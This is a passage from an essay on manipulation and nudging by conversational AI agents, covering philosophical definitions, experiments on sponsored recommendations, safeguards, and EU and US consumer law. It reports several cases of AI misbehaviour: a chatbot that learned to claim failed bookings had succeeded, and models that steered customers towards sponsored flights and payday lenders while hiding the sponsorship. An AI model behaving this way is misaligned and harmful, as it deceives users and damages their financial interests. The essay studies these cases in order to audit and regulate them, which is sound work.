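- **A true but one-sided argument.** The agent recommends the 11:30 and says, "The 07:10 is late on 15 days in 100." It doesn't mention that the 11:30 is late on 20.
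- **A question that omits a rival's strength.** A shopping assistant asks about comfort and battery life because its designer wants to keep a rival's better sound out of the conversation.
- **An appeal to a child's wish to please.** A companion robot tells a six-year-old, "I'd be so happy if you gave Leo a turn."

The robot resembles one that Borenstein and Arkin imagine, which smiles to encourage children to share their toys and looks disappointed if a child refuses. The verdicts in the table are inferences from the four definitions, because the philosophers don't discuss these exact cases.

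| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Bypassing reason | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed default | No | No | Only in the broad sense | Yes, if the designer chose it only because it sells |
| One-sided argument | Yes, if the agent seems neutral | Yes | No | Yes |
| Question that omits a strength | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appeal to a child's wish to please | Probably | Yes, if the child thinks the robot has feelings | Only in the broad sense | Depends on why the designer chose the appeal |

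The one-sided argument shows that honesty about each fact is not enough to rule out manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone keeps another person off a plane by mentioning recent crashes that really happened. The booking agent's line invites the traveller to conclude, wrongly, that the 07:10 is the less punctual flight. If the agent had introduced itself as a salesperson for the 11:30, its influence would no longer be hidden, but the traveller might still draw the false conclusion. The hidden influence and trickery accounts would then disagree about whether the line was manipulative.

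The question about headphones contains no false statement, and the shopper may not form a false belief about either product. It is trickery because it directs attention to battery life, which matters least to this shopper. Both this question and the one-sided argument work through the customer's own reasoning, so neither would count as manipulation under the bypassing account. This is a serious weakness of that account for anyone who reviews conversational agents.

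The accounts disagree most about the disclosed default. The traveller knows what the agent did and why, so nothing important seems hidden. But the agent's profit is no reason for the traveller to take the flight, and the designer may be relying on people's reluctance to change a preselected option. In *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, Calboli argues that even people who notice a default can hardly recognise how strongly it affects them, which makes it virtually impossible to resist. This goes too far, since most people in the vaccination programme mentioned earlier cancelled their appointments. But he is right that disclosing a default doesn't necessarily remove its effect.

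Whether the robot is manipulating the child depends partly on what the child understands. A six-year-old notices the emotional appeal but probably doesn't realise that an engineer wrote it to make children share. The same words might be true if a grandmother said them, but the robot presumably doesn't feel the happiness it describes. The designer could instead have the robot say, "Leo has been waiting for ten minutes. How would you feel?" This also appeals to emotion, but it draws attention to a real reason for sharing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that every such appeal to the Golden Rule is manipulative.

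Calling an influence manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong. Many philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong but that other considerations can outweigh this. The encyclopedia's example is a friend who manipulates someone into not going back to an abusive partner. The friend may be justified, though helping honestly would have been better.

Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. Susser and colleagues think it undermines autonomy, which is people's ability to make decisions they can recognise as their own. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that people can remain fully autonomous while being manipulated. If so, a reviewer who shows that an agent is manipulative needs separate evidence that it reduces its users' autonomy.

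Barnhill suggests that people working in practical ethics often don't need an agreed definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature that makes people suspect manipulation and ask whether it is a problem. A reviewer taking this approach would report that the assistant's question kept the rival's better sound from coming up and that the shopper had no way of noticing. The designer can act on that finding even if they don't agree that the question was manipulative.

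### When nobody chose the words

Now suppose the designer of the shopping assistant forgot about sound quality. The shopper hears the same question and buys the same headphones, but Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation. They require that someone intended to hide the influence, because people expect accidents, but not secret meddling, to affect their decisions. Noggle's 1996 version doesn't apply either, since nobody was trying to mislead the shopper.

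Software that learns from feedback is harder to judge. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users tended to rate a chatbot's replies more highly when it claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, so it learned to make that claim. Nobody told it to, but it made the false claims too regularly for them to be an accident.

Even among people, manipulation may not require a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that, for manipulation, it is enough to want one's own way and be reckless about how one gets it.

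The encyclopedia describes several ways to extend such ideas to software. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that software can't manipulate anyone, or say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Software could also count as manipulative on Klenk's account, since it may operate without any concern for people's reasons. Another option is to blame the designer for not taking enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

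Carroll and colleagues don't choose one definition. They describe four dimensions on which definitions differ, each of which suggests a question for a reviewer.

| Dimension | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does the system earn more reward by changing what users do or think? | A system may not act on an incentive, or may copy manipulative text without having one |
| Intent | Does it choose an influence because of the result? | Researchers disagree about how to test this |
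| Covertness | Are users unaware of how it is trying to influence them? | Users may misunderstand the system, and asking them can prompt a "yes" |
| Harm | Would users have been better off without the influence? | Nobody can observe the alternative, and people disagree about what is better |

To check for an incentive, a reviewer can draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the gym's chatbot, one arrow leads from its message to the visitor's decision and another from that decision to the chatbot's reward, so the chatbot can get more reward by influencing the visitor. This incentive alone doesn't make the chatbot manipulative, because some useful systems have it too. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software would be useless if it didn't change what students believe, and students can agree to this influence.

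Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that the system has a mind. They also cite Hal Ashton's definition, under which the system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. The gym's chatbot could send a second message, records whether visitors join, and earns a point when they do. Its running average also predicts how often each message will succeed, though whether that counts as foresight is debatable.

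Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by Kenton and colleagues that suggests a practical test: an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A reviewer could run the gym's chatbot with simulated visitors who respond better to message A, the plain statement of the price and terms. If the chatbot learns to send message A, it had been sending message B because of its results. A chatbot with a fixed script would keep sending message B. The one in ten messages that the gym's chatbot picks at random don't show intent, even when one misleads somebody.

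By this standard, a system can intend an influence that its designers never intended. Whether this is manipulation depends on the account of manipulation. The gym's chatbot aims to get visitors to join, but it doesn't aim to hide anything, so it falls outside Susser and colleagues' definition. If it learned to leave out the cancellation terms because visitors who knew them rarely joined, it would come much closer to meeting that definition. Klenk's account may already cover the chatbot, because it selects messages without regard to a visitor's reasons for joining. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly focuses on influence that is not accidental.

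Carroll and colleagues still hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those systems become. Susser and colleagues use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A reviewer can therefore ask what the gym could have foreseen when it decided to reward sign-ups and ignore regret, which is easier to answer than a question about the software's intent.

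### Does the defence of nudging cover adaptive agents?

Defenders of nudging deny that it is manipulative in general. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, quotes Sunstein's two main arguments. Like Thaler, Sunstein considers nudges inevitable, so he thinks it is "pointless to wish them away". He also argues that many nudges promote things people value, such as welfare or autonomy. But he rejects nudges with illegitimate aims and thinks public officials should be transparent and avoid manipulation.

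The argument from inevitability doesn't show that any particular nudge is unavoidable. The encyclopedia describes a man on a subway train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately pushes a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes, making the rival late for the interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but he could have avoided that push. Similarly, a caterer has to put some dish first but doesn't have to choose the most profitable one.

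Koralus also doubts that nudges are inevitable in any interesting sense. A choice can have a form that nobody designed to steer people, just as many old cities have layouts that nobody planned. An employer can also ask staff to choose for or against a pension plan without setting a default. Koralus accepts that some defaults have to remain because people don't have enough attention to decide everything this way.

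The second argument is stronger, because a nudge can help people do what they already want. If a traveller has told an agent that she hates early mornings, the agent helps her by listing the 07:10 departure last. Susser and colleagues agree that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are transparent and help correct people's weaknesses. They object to nudges that are hidden and exploit those weaknesses.

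The defence may not extend to an agent that adapts to each person. A cafeteria puts the same fruit at eye level for everyone, so customers can see the arrangement and complain about it together. An adaptive agent can give each user a different nudge and keep the ones that work. Susser and colleagues consider hidden influence more worrying the more precisely it targets someone's weaknesses. Koralus fears, as a future risk rather than a measured effect, that large-scale nudging by AI could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism" by shaping many people's judgements from a few centres and weakening their ability to learn from their own choices.

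Defenders of nudging can reply that adaptation often makes a nudge better. A fixed default suits the average person and may be wrong for everyone else, while an adaptive one can change when it is wrong. People can also ask for this kind of help, as a student does with a maths program. Borenstein and Arkin add that users could decide which nudges a robot may use, which is more control than anyone has over human companions. They suggest this could even increase a user's liberty.

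This is a good reply when the agent adapts to a goal the user has chosen and can change. It doesn't justify the gym's chatbot, which adapts to the gym's goal of selling memberships. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart by asking what the agent would do if the user's goal conflicted with the operator's. If it would still mention the 07:10 first to the traveller who hates early mornings whenever that option earned the operator the most, it isn't adapting to her.

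Koralus would prefer agents that ask questions and help people think for themselves, as Socrates did. Such agents wouldn't tell users what to choose, but the headphone example shows that a question can steer users too.

### Robots that nudge for the good of others

Designers can't defend a nudge by saying it serves the user's own goals if somebody else benefits. Borenstein and Arkin imagine a robot that taps a busy parent to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. The child may be less lonely as a result, but the parent may resent the suggestion that they are a bad parent. Another robot checks its owner's calendar for free time and suggests helping with an adult literacy campaign. These nudges go beyond paternalism because they are mainly meant to help someone other than the owner.

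Designers would also have to decide what counts as good. Borenstein and Arkin illustrate this with John Rawls's theory of justice, under which social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged. But other ethical theories differ, for example on whether a robot may lie to improve someone's well-being, so the designers' choice of theory would itself steer the owner.

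Borenstein and Arkin compare three ways of controlling a robot that nudges its owner. With "opt in", the robot nudges only after the owner has selected that behaviour. With "opt out", it nudges until the owner changes the setting, which would reach more people but relies on status quo bias. With "no way out", the owner can stop the nudges only by not using the robot. Borenstein and Arkin don't settle on one option. Opting in is the best protection against manipulation, because an owner who has asked for reminders about charity knows why the robot brings it up. It works less well for a robot that encourages children to share, since a parent would probably choose the setting and the child would receive the nudge.

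Calboli points out that robots could also adjust how much they reveal to each user. With facial recognition, a robot could explain every nudge to one member of a household and none to another. He asks whether users should be free to choose how much they are told and whether some choices should be off limits. In his example, an obese person whose life may depend on losing weight asks for complete and irrevocable secrecy, believing that any transparency would make a robot's nudges fail. Calboli compares the request to John Stuart Mill's problem of whether people may sell themselves into slavery and leaves the question open.

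It's unclear whether this counts as manipulation under the hidden influence account, because the person knows that the robot is nudging them but not when or how. The main problem is that the person's decision is "irrevocable". If the person could ask for an explanation at any time, they could change their mind when the robot went too far or their goals changed.

A robot could also collect data on which combination of nudging and transparency changes a user's behaviour most. Calboli thinks this could help people reach their goals, but he warns that people who feel watched might resist or avoid the robot. Another danger is that a robot that chose its explanations by their effect on compliance might explain a nudge only when the user was too busy to object. Its explanations would then be another way of steering people, even if they were all true.

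### Is feeling manipulated good evidence?

If experts can't agree on a definition, researchers can instead ask users whether they feel manipulated. Rüger, Janssen and colleagues, in *Testing Nudging Strategies within Conversational Agents*, did this with 110 students in June 2025. The students imagined buying a hoodie for €59.99 and saw a screenshot of a chatbot asking how they wanted it shipped. For 47 of them, the chatbot had preselected the more sustainable option, which cost extra. The other 63 were told that 76% of other customers had chosen that option, a "social proof" nudge.

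The social proof nudge felt more manipulative than the default, scoring 3.89 on a six-point scale compared with 3.06. It also seemed more effective, because students who saw it rated themselves less likely to choose standard shipping (3.66 on another six-point scale, compared with 4.48 for those who saw the default). Both differences were statistically significant. They are surprising because earlier research that Rüger and colleagues cite found that people expect a default, but not social proof, to violate their autonomy.

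The experiment measured perceived manipulation with a single statement, "I felt as if the chatbot had guided my decision." A good adviser also guides people's decisions, so someone could agree with this statement without feeling manipulated. The experiment had no version without a nudge, so it can't show how strongly students would have felt guided by a plain list, or whether the default had any effect.

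Students who felt more manipulated were less likely to choose standard shipping, and Rüger and colleagues conclude that the social proof nudge worked partly through this feeling. It seems at least as plausible that the choice led to the feeling. Students who changed their minds because of the 76% figure may have correctly reported that the chatbot had guided them. The researchers asked about both in the same questionnaire, so the data can't show which came first.

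A low score for feeling manipulated is weak evidence that an agent isn't manipulative. If manipulation is hidden influence, people can't recognise it while it is working. Most users of the persuasive bookshop chatbot noticed no bias. A preselected option may score low because it is harmless or because nobody paid attention to it. The feeling is better evidence of open pressure, since the parent of a nagging teenager knows they are being pressured.

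A high score doesn't prove manipulation either. If the 76% is true, customers learn something about what others do, which may be a modest reason to do the same, but if the shop invented the figure, it is tricking them. Customers who can't check the figure would feel the same in both cases, so a reviewer needs the shop's sales records as well as the customers' answers.

Asking people again after explaining what the agent did and why would be more informative. Susser and colleagues' martini lover, for example, feels manipulated only after learning about the friends' plan. Even then, the wording of a question can lead people to agree that something influenced them, as Carroll and colleagues warn. They also discuss asking people afterward whether they approve of a change, but a successful influence may have altered what people approve of.

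The score would be especially misleading if designers tried to improve it. A shop that wanted its chatbot to feel less manipulative could replace a true statement about other customers with a preselected option that the chatbot never mentions. The chatbot's score might improve, but customers would know less about how it was influencing them.

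## Choosing safeguards and meeting the law

When a reviewer finds a line that tricks people, the simplest remedy is to delete it. A booking agent works just as well without the line "Fares on this route reach €420." Other influences are harder to remove, because the agent has to mention some flight first and ask some question, and the service may depend on commissions from airlines. For these, the designer has to choose a safeguard that meets at least the legal minimum.

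### Disclosure

Disclosure should protect people from hidden influence. Its most basic form is telling users that they are talking to a machine, which Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires unless this is obvious. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether current systems disclose this in single exchanges in English. Most did so at high rates by default, but disclosure failed in some common uses, and instructions to hide the truth easily suppressed it. An operator that gives its agent a human name and job should therefore check how it answers "Are you a person?"

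Knowing that an agent is a machine doesn't reveal whose interests it serves or how it is trying to influence a choice. Nallur and colleagues want designers to make nudges visible too. They cite a study of cybersecurity decisions by Verena Zimmermann and Karen Renaud, who found that visible nudges still work. This reassures defenders of nudging, because designers can be open about a nudge without losing its benefit. Someone who wants a safe password has little reason to resist a hint about choosing one.

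In the bookshop experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce steering. Like the other result, this suggests that people may follow an influence even when they know about it. That possibility reassures defenders of nudging but worries consumer advocates, who want a label to help shoppers resist a seller whose goal they don't share. Neither result shows that disclosure never changes choices, and the bookshop experiment was too small to rule out a useful reduction in steering.

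Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers saw which books were sponsored without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. The chatbot argued the same way when books were labelled, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality or relevance. When the researchers later explained the experiment, about as many people gave up their books as in the unlabelled version, which suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. A more informative disclosure, which the experiment did not test, might be, "This publisher pays us, and my instructions are to recommend its book over the other four."

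*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), a position paper on AI search, proposes labelling the answer itself when its sources or wording reflect a commercial connection. It also warns that too many labels can backfire, and recommends experiments that vary their wording and placement. These experiments should measure whether people understand the commercial tie and look for alternatives, as well as what they choose, since a shopper who knows who paid may still want the product.

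### Neutral questions

A neutral question should prevent an agent from leaving out what matters most to the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* also tested a more elaborate safeguard, a mathematical certificate that a recommendation can't be far wrong. After the shopper's answer, the software considers every set of preferences that fits it and finds the largest loss a product could cause:

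R(*a*) = max over *w* of [best available U*w* − U*w*(*a*)]

Here *w* is a set of weights that fits the answer, U*w*(*a*) is the value of product *a* to a shopper with those weights, and "best available" includes buying nothing. The software picks the product with the smallest R and certifies it if R is at most 0.05. Otherwise it asks a neutral question.

For the headphones, a shopper who says "comfort matters more than battery life" might still care only about sound. That shopper could lose 0.5275 with Product B, which has better comfort, so the software can't certify B. With Product A, a shopper who cares only about comfort could lose even more. If the agent asks whether sound or comfort matters more and the shopper answers "sound", the worst case for A is a shopper who values the two equally. That shopper would lose only 0.0225, so the software can certify A.

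The certificate did no better than asking a neutral question at the start. It approved a recommendation in 34 of 40 cases after neutral questions but in only 16 after targeted ones. It also blocked some good recommendations. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 cases, and the software could certify only four of these after a targeted question.

The calculation needs honest answers and a formula for what each shopper values, which a real shop doesn't have. The certificate might still help a reviewer find conversations where the agent learned too little to recommend anything.

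### Separating advertising from advice

Separation should stop a sponsor from influencing what the agent tells the user. Salvi and colleagues propose making it mandatory, though they did not test it. Their experiment offers indirect support, because people chose sponsored books less than half as often when the chatbot only listed them first as when it was instructed to promote them. Separation has to cover the whole conversation. In the headphone experiment, the software that made the recommendation had no information about the sponsor, but the targeted question still influenced what it recommended.

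OpenAI puts ads in ChatGPT outside the answers. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads do not influence the answers, and the company labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. When the test began in February 2026, it barred ads for users it believed to be under 18 and near topics such as health and politics. OpenAI then extended ads to 31 European countries, as Kitson reported in *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (2026). By October, ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

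In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people seldom dismissed the ads. This is poor evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertisers, since people who don't notice steering have no reason to lose trust. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same questions many times with different advertisers, or with none, and compare the answers.

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promises to keep its assistant free of ads, including ads beside the conversation. It gives the example of a user who can't sleep: an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, while one with ads might also look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even separate ads would reward a company for keeping people in the chat, when the most useful conversation might be short.

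OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether a company can earn money from ads without letting them shape its product. OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access. Anthropic expects advertising incentives to spread once they become part of revenue targets. It accepts that other companies might reasonably decide differently, and it promises to explain any change to its own policy. But subscriptions also give a company a reason to keep users coming back, so a reviewer needs to also check what an ad-free agent is rewarded for.

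### How models handle a conflict of interest

A company that builds its agent on someone else's model can't assume that the model will protect customers. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking agents. The operator's standing instructions suggested prioritising airlines that paid a commission, but didn't require it. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random and ran each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer 100 times.

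In the first test, the model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, a customer asked to book with a particular airline, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. They also had a customer in serious financial trouble ask for advice while the instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans.

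| Behaviour | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Didn't disclose the sponsorship when bringing up another flight | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Recommended a payday lender | Over 60% | Over 60% | Over 60% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover different customers and levels of reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus did best on the price and loan tests but almost never disclosed a sponsorship, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. The loan instructions asked for promotion only when "necessary for the user's benefit", but the other models still promoted loans.

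Checking facts would not have caught the problem, because Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers when models brought up a sponsored flight. On average, though, the models left out the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time. In the first test, they also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers whose occupation suggested wealth (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (49%).

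Instructing a model to put customers first is not a reliable remedy. The instruction made most models recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. An operator needs to test such an instruction on the model it uses, and again after changing models.

The customers were simulated, and newer models have replaced those in the table. The results also don't show that ChatGPT's ads influence its answers, because the researchers put the commercial goal in the model's instructions, and OpenAI says it doesn't do this. The wording of the goal may also matter. In the headphone experiment, a newer model's questions stayed balanced when it was told only that the platform would benefit from a sale.

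### Friction, refusal and outside audit

An extra step before a costly choice should stop people from agreeing in a hurry. Before taking payment for a non-refundable ticket, a booking agent could list all the suitable flights again and ask the traveller to name one. EU law offers a similar protection after purchase by letting consumers withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days. Airline tickets are an exception, so a pause before payment matters more for them.

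The bookshop experiment suggests that a pause alone may achieve little. Most people who had kept a sponsored book still wanted it after the researchers revealed the promotion, and a delay without that information would probably change fewer minds. Friction also has to apply equally to all options. If a single "yes" books the flight that is more profitable for the seller but the cheap one needs three confirmations, the safeguard has become sludge, meaning friction that works against the user.

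Letting users refuse nudges protects those who don't want the agent to influence them at all. Nallur and colleagues argue that users should be able to refuse or withdraw consent without any artificial penalty. A traveller might tell the agent, "List the flights and don't recommend any." The reviewer can check whether the agent complies, both then and at the next booking. If the agent adapts, the refusal should cover the goal of the nudge, such as selling insurance, and not just one message. Otherwise someone who declines insurance after a warning about lost luggage may next be told how many other travellers bought it.

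ChatGPT's free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages. Someone who can't afford a subscription therefore loses messages by refusing ads, though OpenAI could say that this isn't a penalty because ads pay for those messages. Nallur and colleagues also want designers to avoid any economic incentive to accept a nudge, and it's doubtful that the arrangement meets that stricter standard.

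Outside audits should catch problems that a company overlooks or has a reason to ignore. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent checks of both the operator's instructions and the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues add that websites should be responsible for their own chatbots, because the same model can behave differently under different instructions. Their method would suit an auditor because it assigns sponsors at random, which keeps a model's tendency to favour a particular airline from being mistaken for commercial bias, and repeats trials to reveal behaviour that one conversation might miss.

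None of these researchers tested whether refusal settings or audits reduce steering in practice. An audit also goes out of date if the agent keeps learning, so the auditor needs to repeat it after major changes and sample conversations in between.

### Questions for each stage of a nudge's life

Safeguards are easier to add before an agent has customers, so Nallur and colleagues propose questions for each stage of a nudge's life cycle. The questions are based on four principles: a nudge should bring a measurable benefit, be possible to refuse, have fair results, and be visible. They apply the questions to their imagined electronic wallet, which would round up each purchase and save the difference, as some real wallets already do, and would also use AI to recommend investments. The table summarises their questions, with some invented answers.

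| Stage | Questions | For the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Whose relationships does the wallet affect? Where does it nudge, and which bias does each nudge use? How does it explain its principles? | Users want control, while their children depend on the money being safe. Rounding up relies on status quo bias if the designer turns it on from the start. |
| Design | How does the wallet communicate its intentions and limits? How do people tell it what they want? How does the team monitor it? | Each recommendation comes with a reason. One tap stops all recommendations and leaves the rest of the wallet working. |
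| Deployment | What new relationships does large-scale use create? Which values give way in a conflict? What suffers when feedback comes late? | A bad investment may take years to show, so the team follows a sample of users and doesn't wait for complaints. |

The questions can help designers find problems, but someone still has to decide how much risk suits a user who knows little about finance, and when frequent reminders become harassment. Nallur and colleagues compare the designer with a doctor, who also has to balance benefit and harm but sees the patient. A designer may hear about harm late or never, and may be unable to list in advance the harms an adaptive system could cause. Nallur and colleagues accept that a team might have to nudge less often, or less effectively, to keep the system under control.

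Their position paper doesn't test whether teams that answer these questions build better products. A team can at least combine the questions with an assumption log, which would require it to record the expected benefit of each nudge and the result that would disprove that benefit.

CNPEN, the French ethics committee, holds that a machine can't be responsible for what it says. Responsibility is shared among the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects data and optimises the learning system, and the manufacturer. Their shares depend on the case, but developers and manufacturers always bear some. The wallet's makers therefore couldn't blame its learning algorithm for a harmful recommendation.

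The opinion contains thirteen recommendations on the use of chatbots, ten design principles and eleven research questions, based on a discussion of topics including manipulation, vulnerable people, emotional interaction and evaluation. One of its main concerns is how well the public understands what chatbots can do, including manipulate people. CNPEN wants public authorities to support education, evaluate short-term effects and enable society-wide experiments to study long-term ones. It adopted the opinion in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and expected the discussion to continue over the next three to five years.

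A technical standard could turn such principles into checks, but the one on nudging is unfinished. The engineering association IEEE approved the project to develop it, P7008, in June 2017. An earlier project description, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" that influence behaviour or emotions. The current *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* focuses on how organisations design, monitor and evaluate systems that adapt their influence. It would require organisations to produce specific evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. Nallur and his co-authors belong to the working group, but their paper doesn't represent the group's position. Until IEEE approves the standard, no company can truthfully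 claim that its agent meets it.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems. The ban has applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published non-binding guidelines on the prohibited practices. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how the article is interpreted. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three conditions matter most for a conversational agent, and all of them must be met for the ban to apply.

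**Technique.** The system must use subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Despite the word "purposefully", under the guidelines a system can meet this condition even if nobody intended it to manipulate, for example because it learned manipulative techniques in training. According to the preamble to the Act, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself manipulation.

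**Distortion.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to do so, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An experiment comparing it with a neutral version provides evidence of whether it changed their decisions.

The decision must cause **significant harm** to someone, or be reasonably likely to. Nallur and colleagues quote a draft of the preamble that refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. Under the guidelines, the factors include how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

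A separate ban in the same article covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It applies even without a deceptive technique, but only if there is distorted behaviour and significant harm. The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover a robot that appealed to a child's wish to please if the child merely shared a toy as a result.

### EU rules on unfair practices

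The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. Under it, a business misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a practice and this is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, such as showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking, or falsely claiming that an offer will be available only for a very short time.

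The Digital Services Act also bars online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. The ban does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers, and a company's own booking chatbot may not count as a platform.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal keeps the substance of the old rules and adds nearly twenty fairly specific duties. The Brussels Times reported in *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) that it would ban dark patterns such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. Fines in the wider package could reach 6% of global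 turnover for cross-border abuses. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes an off switch for addictive features, which would give users a legal way to refuse them.

The proposal is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has taken a position. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the proposal covers AI agents acting on people's behalf, and cites the Commission's estimate that it could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights and objects that the proposal still relies too much on users to protect themselves. The results on labels partly support her, since labels also rely on users in this way. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer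 Protection*, say it is still unclear whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents.

### US consumer protection law

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh the injury.

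These rules apply to chatbots even though they don't mention AI. Wu and colleagues point to a 2020 FTC complaint against the operator of LendEDU, a loan comparison website, over rankings that looked objective but depended on payment. An agent that calls a sponsored flight "the best option" does something similar. Wu and colleagues also cite the FTC's criticism of repeated prompts that wear people down, such as a choice between "accept" and "remind me later".

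In September 2025, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about their chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, it asked how the companies earn money from users' engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. Such an order is not a finding that a company broke the law.

### Testing an undisclosed recommendation

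Suppose a booking agent tells a traveller, "The 11:30 is the best flight for you", and hides that the airline pays for the recommendation. The traveller books it for €165 but would otherwise have taken the 07:10 for €140. This case is invented, and the assessments in the table are inferences from the legal tests.

| Rule | What a regulator would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | Probably fails, because €25 is a small loss |
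| EU unfair practices directive | A hidden commercial purpose that is likely to change an average consumer's decision | Probably a breach |
| US rule on deception | A misleading claim or omission that matters to a reasonable consumer | Probably a breach |
| US rule on unfairness | Substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Possibly a breach |

If the agent changes the choice of 100,000 travellers and each pays €25 more, they spend an extra €2.5 million in total, although some may be glad to start later. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. The AI Act is less clear on this. Article 5 covers harm to groups, and the preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, but that description fits one person who loses money every month better than 100,000 people who each lose €25 once.

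The result changes if the same agent sells loans. A payday loan could push someone in financial trouble further into debt, which might well count as significant harm. If the agent targeted that person because they were poor, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could also apply.

Even a clear breach may go unpunished. A traveller who doesn't know about the payment won't complain, and one who finds out may not bother over €25. Regulators, like outside auditors, need the operator's instructions, its contracts with airlines and a large sample of conversations, because a single receipt doesn't show the pattern.

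Some small harms don't involve a purchase. A companion app that delays each goodbye by a minute takes up its users' time, and the proposed off switch would help only those who think to use it. The slanted headphone question is harder to catch because the agent makes no false claim. A regulator might treat the question as hidden advertising if a sponsor had paid for it. If a designer had forgotten to ask about sound, the shopper would lose just as much, but the law would probably offer no remedy.
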